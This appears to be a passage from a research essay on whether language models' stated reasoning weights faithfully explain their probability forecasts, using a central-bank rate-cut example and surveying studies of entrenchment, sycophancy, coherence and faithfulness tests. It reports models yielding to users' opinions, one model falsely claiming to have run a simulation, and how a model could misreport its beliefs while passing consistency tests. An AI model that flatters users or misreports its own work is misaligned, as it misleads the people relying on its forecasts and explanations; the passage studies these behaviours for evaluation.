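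When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt, and averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. When M is 0.037, a forecast that starts at 80% gains an average of 1.5 points more per step than one that starts at 40%. The difference is small, but it can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, M never differed significantly from zero.

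A positive M can reflect either entrenchment or good reasoning. If a model's first guesses are too close to 50%, good reasoning should push the high ones up and the low ones down, making M positive. But good reasoning should also improve accuracy, and He and colleagues found worse Brier scores where M was further from zero. Entrenchment is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for these older models. The study is only indirect evidence about how a model handles a challenge, because it covers the model's own reasoning and not its response to outside evidence.

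Holding to the first view flattens the ratio between the inflation and speech revisions only if it shrinks large revisions by a greater proportion than small ones. Suppose the new forecast is a blend of 30% of the old figure and 70% of the forecast the model would make afresh, roughly as in the clinical study. The falls shrink from 18 and 3 points to 12.6 and 2.1, and the ratio is still six. A constant upward pull of 1 point would leave falls of 17 and 2, which raises the ratio to 8.5. The ratio would flatten if, for example, the model kept to its original verdict that a cut is more likely than not and so never went below 50%. Its forecast would then fall 12 points after the inflation challenge and 3 after the speech challenge, a ratio of four.

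### Yielding to the challenger

Sycophancy more easily makes the revisions for major and minor factors similar, because a model that gives way to anyone who objects will also lower its forecast when a user disputes the minor factor. But a person's opinion can be evidence. If a user who follows the central bank closely doubts that a cut is coming, a sensible forecaster may give that doubt some weight.

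Atwell and colleagues try to separate the two by presenting the same evidence with no opinion attached, with a named third party's opinion that the outcome will happen, and with the user's opinion that it will. They measure sycophancy as the shift in the model's probability when the opinion is the user's instead of the third party's. In log-odds, this shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model.

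The control is imperfect because the third party is identified only by a common first name. A user may know more about the case than a stranger does, so part of the extra shift could be rational. The comparison also leaves out the shift that comes from hearing anyone's opinion, which made up most of GPT-4o mini's total shift of 0.40.

To see what such shifts would do to the rate-cut test, suppose that a model responds perfectly to both challenges, then moves further because the user is the one objecting. Suppose also that a doubting user has as much influence as the agreeing users in the study:

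| Model | Extra shift in log-odds | Fall for inflation | Fall for the speech | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sycophancy | 0 | 18 points | 3 points | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 19.7 points | 4.7 points | 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 26.4 points | 11.7 points | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 32.4 points | 18.5 points | 1.8 |

Even the mildest case lowers the ratio noticeably, because an extra 1.7 points is a lot when the correct fall is 3.

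Sycophancy can also hide under-reaction. In models that had revised too little, adding the user's opinion usually brought the updated probability closer to the one implied by Bayes' rule, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. A model that should lower its forecast by 18 points might lower it by 9 because of the evidence and another 9 because of the user's opinion. Testing only the inflation challenge would show a perfect response, but in the speech challenge the forecast would fall by about 10 points instead of 3.

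Training can change this behaviour, though not always in the intended way. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers, and the extra shift for a user's opinion dropped from 1.16 to 0.12. Much of that drop came from the model deferring more to third parties, whose opinions had shifted its answers by about zero before training and shifted them by 0.66 afterwards. The total influence of other people's opinions therefore fell by only a third.

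### Can faulty updating explain a ratio near one?

Here is what the different faults would do to a model whose stated weights are correct:

| Fault | Fall for inflation | Fall for the speech | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | 3 points | 6 |
| Every revision is half the right size | 9 points | 1.5 points | 6 |
| Every revision is twice the right size | 36 points | 6 points | 6 |
| The forecast never goes below 50% | 12 points | 3 points | 4 |
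| Any objection takes off 7 extra points | 25 points | 10 points | 2.5 |
| Revisions are a quarter of the right size, and any objection takes off 7 extra points | 11.5 points | 7.75 points | 1.5 |

EvolveCast reports general under-reaction, which can't explain a flat result by itself because it shrinks both revisions by the same factor and leaves their ratio at six. General overreaction, as in the biology study, doesn't change the ratio either. These faults would matter to someone relying on the size of a forecast's change, but not to someone using the weights to decide which premise to check.

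A fault in updating brings the ratio near one only if it adds about the same amount to both revisions while the response to the evidence itself is weak. Under-reaction combined with sycophancy would have this effect, as would a habit of moving by a standard amount, say 7 points, whenever an article seems relevant. The clinical study counts against such a habit, because the model's response almost always grew with the strength of the evidence. But that was one small model reading numbers from a chart, and the strength of the evidence is less clearly marked in news articles.

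A placebo challenge, which is an objection without content, would detect sycophancy. If the forecast doesn't move after the placebo but falls by 7 points after each real challenge, a defender of this view has to argue that the model under-reacts specifically to evidence against its key factor. This is possible, since a model might discount evidence against a premise on which its whole forecast rests. If so, it should also lower the probability of that premise only slightly, which can be checked by asking for the probability again. But if the model puts the probability of falling inflation below 50%, again rates a cut as unlikely without falling inflation, and still barely changes its forecast, little distinguishes faulty updating from stated weights that never described the forecast.

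One way to test this view is to challenge a model's forecasts, then compare both the forecasts implied by its new probabilities and the ones it gives directly with actual outcomes. If the implied forecasts are more accurate over many questions, the weights contain information that the model doesn't use in its direct forecasts, which would support this view. If the direct forecasts are more accurate, the weights are the less reliable part. The biology study came close to this test by comparing the models' updates with experts' ranking of which experiments were most relevant. Even the best match was weak, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. But the researchers didn't ask the models to rank the experiments, so it's unclear whether the models couldn't rank them correctly or just didn't update in line with the correct ranking.

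## What a mismatch shows about the faithfulness of the reasoning

In the earlier worked case, the forecast fell 12 points after the inflation challenge and 8 after the speech challenge, although the model's own probabilities implied falls of 18 and 3. The three views explain this mismatch differently. Experiments can settle part of the disagreement, but part of it is about what it means to call an explanation faithful.

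### Naming the causes and predicting the response

In the strict sense that Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020, a faithful explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Mainly inflation" is then faithful only if the inflation figures really did most to produce the 62%. Mayne and colleagues use the more practical standard of whether an explanation helps an observer predict related answers. Their score, the share of prediction errors that the explanation eliminates, is

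(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

An observer who is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%.

An explanation can meet the practical standard but fail the strict one. Suppose a model's forecast follows the market price of a rate cut, but its stated explanation is that the forecast depends on inflation. Traders react to inflation figures, so in real briefings high inflation figures usually appear with a lower price, and the forecast falls. A reader who believes the explanation will predict most of these forecasts correctly, even though the stated cause is wrong.

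The reverse can happen too. The model may have raised its forecast because of the inflation figures and truthfully reported this, even though a collapse in bank lending would have led it to the same number without them. A reader who then learns that the figures were wrong will expect the forecast to fall a lot and see it barely change. Mayne and colleagues give another example, from earlier work, in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. An observer can't use that explanation to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill without knowing what the model thinks the bill weighs. Similarly, a reader can't predict the response to a challenge without knowing how convincing the model found the article.

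The challenge experiment tests prediction directly, but whether it also reveals causes is disputed. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of outputs alone show only whether a model's statements are consistent. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the model's answers, the answers depend on that input, which is a fact about how the model reasons. A 12-point fall does show that the forecast depends on the article about the rent figures, but the fall could come from the article's tone instead of its bearing on inflation.

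*RFEval* (2026) requires the reasoning and the answer to form a consistent line of argument. It also requires that inserting contrary reasoning change the position the model takes in its later reasoning or its answer. Neither requirement concerns the size of the change, so a model could meet both and still revise its forecast by the same 7 points for inflation and the speech.

Some researchers look for causes inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds concepts that are active both when the model writes out its reasoning and when it answers directly. It subtracts those concepts from the model's activations and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. If the probability doesn't drop, the shared concepts may not affect the answer. For the rate cut, a tester would subtract the concept of falling inflation and see whether the 62% fell. This would be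 better evidence about causes than any article, but such measures can conflict. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one measure of whether the reasoning was necessary ranked two models in the reverse of the order predicted by an outside criterion, while gradient-based measures ranked them as predicted.

Matching updates can also mislead. If the weights are still visible in the conversation, the model can calculate the implied update from them and forecast 44%. The list of weights then helps cause the new forecast, so it correctly explains the 44% even if something else produced the original 62%.

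Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as consistency between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. Developers can train the description to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the description. In the rate-cut example, the model would learn either to report a smaller weight for inflation or to revise its forecast further when inflation is in doubt. Both would remove the mismatch, but only reporting a smaller weight would describe the model's original forecast more accurately. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since a model that always forecasts 50% and gives every premise a weight of zero is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore want training to reward correct answers as well.

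A tester can check whether inflation affects the forecast by hiding the weights and changing the inflation figures in the briefing while holding the market price fixed, then changing the price while holding the inflation figures fixed. If the forecast responds only to the price, the stated weights do not describe what drives the forecast in this case, even if they predict forecasts well in ordinary use.

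### Whether there is one belief to report

A model's report of how much weight it gives a premise can be faithful only if that weight is reasonably stable. If the model's probability of a rate cut depends on how and where someone asks, there may be no single weight for inflation to report.

Economists and philosophers use bets to test whether probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 62% chance of a rate cut in one conversation and a 45% chance of no cut in another. A bettor using those probabilities would pay 62p for a ticket that pays £1 if the bank cuts and 45p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost £1.07 and return £1, so the bettor loses 7p whatever the bank does. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster is open to one if and only if the stated probabilities could not all come from one consistent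 set of beliefs.

The same method can check a forecast against its premises. Suppose the model gives a 52% chance that inflation is falling and the bank cuts, and a 6% chance that inflation isn't falling and the bank cuts. These add up to 58%, but the model puts the chance of a cut at 62%. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on the cut for 62p and buy tickets on the two narrower cases from it for 58p in total. If the bank cuts, the bettor owes the model £1 and collects £1 on one of the narrower tickets. If it doesn't, no ticket pays out. The bettor keeps 4p either way.

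Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran such tests on 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. In one particularly incoherent case, a model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, which add up to 78.3%, but assigned 81.7% to the two ranges combined.

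Their measure of incoherence is the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities consistent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any one probability. The average was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The first is negligible compared with even the 3-point fall that the speech challenge warrants, but the second is larger than the 18-point fall for inflation. A mismatch in a model like Mistral Small may therefore show nothing specific about how it reports its weights.

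The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

Their experiments with GPT-OSS-120B raise two problems for the challenge test. The model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its inconsistencies were not mostly random, and averaging many forecasts would not remove them. Adding text to the prompt also made the probabilities less consistent, whether the text was a real news headline about the company or a remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The worst remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. A challenge also adds text, so it might change the model's probabilities for reasons unrelated to inflation. When the researchers asked all 14 questions at once, the incoherence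 almost disappeared.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast on questions about real future events. They tested whether two wordings of a question got the same probability, whether a narrower event got a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 100%. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

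These rates may make the problem look worse than it is, because in principle a one-point difference between two wordings counts as much as a 20-point difference. Andrews and Sarkar report the sizes of the differences, which are more useful. But the results of both studies raise the same difficulty for anyone testing stated weights. If the tester asks for the weights and forecasts in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones agree with them. Answers from separate conversations may disagree only because the model is generally inconsistent across conversations.

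Filbry and colleagues suggest that models lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. A model might instead have a stable view of the central bank but make a different error each time it turns that view into a number. The outputs alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

A belief should also guide action. Yamin and colleagues found a discrepancy between models' stated probabilities and their decisions about patients in all 16 combinations of four model setups and four medical tasks, but its size varied. Predicting the patient's condition from both the decision and the stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the average squared error by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The researchers also checked whether a higher stated probability shifted decisions towards those that make more sense if the patient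 is ill. The shift was clearly consistent in nine combinations and clearly inconsistent in only one.

Yamin and colleagues also compared each model's overall probability of a condition with the one implied by its conditional probabilities. The same arithmetic links the rate forecast to its premises. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the data, and those whose decisions fitted their probabilities well were not necessarily consistent in this way. A model can therefore act on its stated forecast while giving conditional probabilities that imply a different one. This counts against assuming that a rate forecast and its stated weights express the same belief.

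A tester can deal with this by measuring the ordinary inconsistency first. Suppose the answers to two wordings of the rate question, averaged over many separate conversations, differ by 6 points. A 6-point gap between the actual and implied updates would then not be evidence that the model misreported a weight. If the answers differ by only half a point and the gap is still 6, the model's forecast and reported weights are both stable but inconsistent with each other, which gives the tester reason to question whether the reported weights are faithful.

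### Taking the arithmetic away from the model

If the weights are sound and the model errs only in updating, it should forecast better when it just interprets the evidence and a program combines its judgements. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *LEAP*. The model reads each piece of evidence in isolation and labels how strongly that piece supports each possible outcome. Fixed rules turn the labels into likelihoods, which are the probabilities of seeing that evidence under each outcome. A program then uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihoods with a prior, the probability the system assigns to each outcome before looking at any evidence.

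Suppose the prior for a rate cut is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the inflation report is twice as likely if the bank cuts as if it doesn't, the odds become 4 to 3. If the speech is 1.25 times as likely, they become 5 to 3, a forecast of 62.5%. The system then removes each item in turn and recalculates. The forecast is 45.5% without the inflation report and 57.1% without the speech, so the two items contribute 17 and 5.4 points. These weights describe the forecast exactly because the program calculated the forecast from them, but the model could still have misread the report.

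Chen and colleagues compared this with having the same model read all the evidence and forecast directly:

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, LEAP | Brier score, direct | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
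| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

Part of the benefit comes from the prior. On a subset of the questions, the direct method had a Brier score of 0.269 and LEAP had 0.206, but LEAP without the prior had 0.281. The prior doesn't explain all of the benefit, because the direct method improved only to 0.250 when the researchers gave it the same prior and averaged two forecasts to match LEAP's computing budget. LEAP also halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy. More cautious forecasts could explain that improvement, but caution alone wouldn't make more of the answers correct.

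This is decent evidence that models can interpret individual pieces of evidence better than they can combine them. It is weaker evidence that their stated weights are sound, because nobody asked these models which factors mattered most. The benchmark included questions about finding information as well as forecasts, and all five models were older or cheaper.

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from factors instead of articles. A model generates many factors, and the system picks out the ones that apply to the case. The model then estimates how probable the outcome is given each factor alone. One formula combines these estimates as if the factors were independent. A second formula groups related factors under a hidden common cause, so that "inflation is falling" and "price pressures are easing" don't count as two reasons. The final probability is a weighted average of the two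 results.

The main test checked whether a model's probabilities matched people's judgements about which of two facts more strongly supported the same outcome. This is close to testing proportionality, but with human judgements in place of the model's own weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores 0.333, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.470 when it gave its probabilities directly and 0.606 with ANCHOR. In a separate analysis, replacing the model's estimates with ones based on simple frequencies lowered ANCHOR's score from 0.596 to 0.483, so the model's estimates contained real information.

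The most relevant result comes from a baseline in which the researchers showed each model both facts and asked which gave more support. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.534 this way, compared with 0.470 for its separate probabilities, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.542, compared with 0.425. As the updating view predicts, both models were better at judging which consideration was stronger than at moving their probabilities accordingly. But seeing both facts at once makes the task easier, the questions were about everyday planning, and the models are well behind the current ones.

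*WorldReasoner* found that explicit causal structure did not help when the model still had to produce the probability itself. Its agents answered questions that had already been resolved, using only evidence from before a simulated forecast date. Some of them also built a causal graph of events. Over 525 combinations of model and question, the average accuracy was:

| What the agent did | Accuracy |
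|---|---|
| Answered from memory | 58.7% |
| Built a graph from memory | 56.6% |
| Searched for evidence | 68.8% |
| Searched for evidence and built a graph | 64.4% |

Building a graph lowered accuracy for all six models when they had search, but without search it raised accuracy for three and lowered it for the other three. *WorldReasoner* concludes that agents can find relevant evidence and causal events but struggle to turn them into a well-calibrated probability.

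That fits the updating view, but the graphs may simply have been poor. Agents that searched and built graphs recovered only 9.8% of the events that a later analysis judged most important, though the matching rules were strict and human reviewers accepted only 68% of the events they checked in that analysis. The graphs may also have described the topic without much influencing the forecasts. Calculating a forecast from each agent's own graph and comparing it with the agent's direct answer would help separate these explanations.

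Arithmetic errors are becoming a less likely explanation for a mismatch. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and laboratory tests, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and compared their conclusions with the exact Bayesian answer. In one example, Gemma 4 gave a protein a probability of 64.3% without written reasoning and the correct 96.7% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a harder problem, which required a simulation, almost exactly when it could run code. The researchers suggest that strict systems for controlling how models update may no longer be necessary. But these prompts supplied every likelihood, while a central bank forecaster has to estimate how likely a rent error or a persuasive speech would be. Arithmetic is at fault if a reasoning model still forecasts badly from known probabilities, but a model that does so only on open questions may have inaccurate likelihoods or inaccurate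 stated weights.

### Telling the explanations apart

The same flat response can have several causes, and more than one may be present. Here are the control results that would indicate each of them:

| Diagnosis | What has happened | Control result that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective challenge | The model didn't believe the article or already knew what it contained | When asked again, the model still puts the premise close to 70% |
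| Backup causes | Another factor would bring about a cut anyway | Each challenge alone moves the forecast little, but challenging both causes together moves it a lot |
| Pressure from the user | The model gives way to objections in general | A placebo challenge lowers the forecast by about as much |
| Unstable answers | The model has no consistent forecast to explain | Two wordings of the same question differ by as much as the mismatch |
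| Wrong-sized update | The model doesn't carry the change in the premise through to the forecast | Forecasts calculated from its new probabilities prove more accurate than its direct ones |
| Misreported weight | The forecast depends mainly on something else | The premise becomes less likely and its stated weight stays the same, but the forecast responds much more to another input, such as the market price |

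Suppose the falls of 12 and 8 points came from challenges that both lowered their premises to 40%, the conditional probabilities stayed the same, and different wordings of the question gave the same forecast. A placebo lowers the forecast by 4 points, so pressure accounts for 4 points of each fall, leaving 8 and 4. With that correction, the response to the speech is about right, but the response to inflation is less than half of what it should be. The tester then lowers the market price in the briefing by 10 points and changes nothing else, and the forecast falls by 9. This points to a misreported weight, because the market price, which the model left off its list, has more influence than the factor at the top.

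Without a result like the last one, a misreported weight is hard to tell from an update of the wrong size. Even if calculated forecasts prove more accurate than direct ones over many resolved questions, that might only be because the model knows how central banks behave, and its own forecasts may or may not depend on that knowledge.

### What a reader may infer

If the mismatch is large and repeatable, the listed weights are not a safe guide to how this forecast will respond to news. After a surprising inflation figure, a reader should run the model again instead of adjusting the 62% by hand. They should also check how the forecast changes when the market price is missing from the briefing.

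One mismatch isn't enough to conclude that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is sceptical of models' explanations, but it warns against treating single runs as evidence about faithfulness, because models' answers vary from run to run.

A mismatch also doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In *WorldReasoner*, agents that searched and built graphs recovered 10.8% of the important events when their forecasts were correct and 8.0% when they were incorrect, so correct forecasts often came with poor causal accounts. A mismatch doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect either, because the model may have used it to decide that a cut was more likely than not and taken the exact number from somewhere else.

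To be deceptive, the model would need some information about what its forecast depends on, and would have to report something else because of the effect on the reader. A mismatch is equally compatible with the model not knowing what its forecast depends on. On the harder protein problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false account without any apparent motive. When it couldn't run code, it claimed to have run a simulation, then gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and used the result. It seems to have made up the first simulation because it couldn't run one.

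A perfect match wouldn't rule out deception either. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests, which can show only that its answers and decisions are consistent with each other.

Changing the audience would give better evidence. A tester could tell the model in some conversations that the reader dislikes forecasts copied from markets, and in others that the reader doesn't mind. If the forecast follows the market price equally closely in both cases, but the model mentions the price only to the reader who doesn't mind, its explanation depends on who is reading. That could still be a habit of saying what people like to hear, which training can produce without any intention to mislead. To show such an intention, researchers would need evidence from the model's activations that it represents its reliance on the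 price even while it attributes the forecast to inflation.
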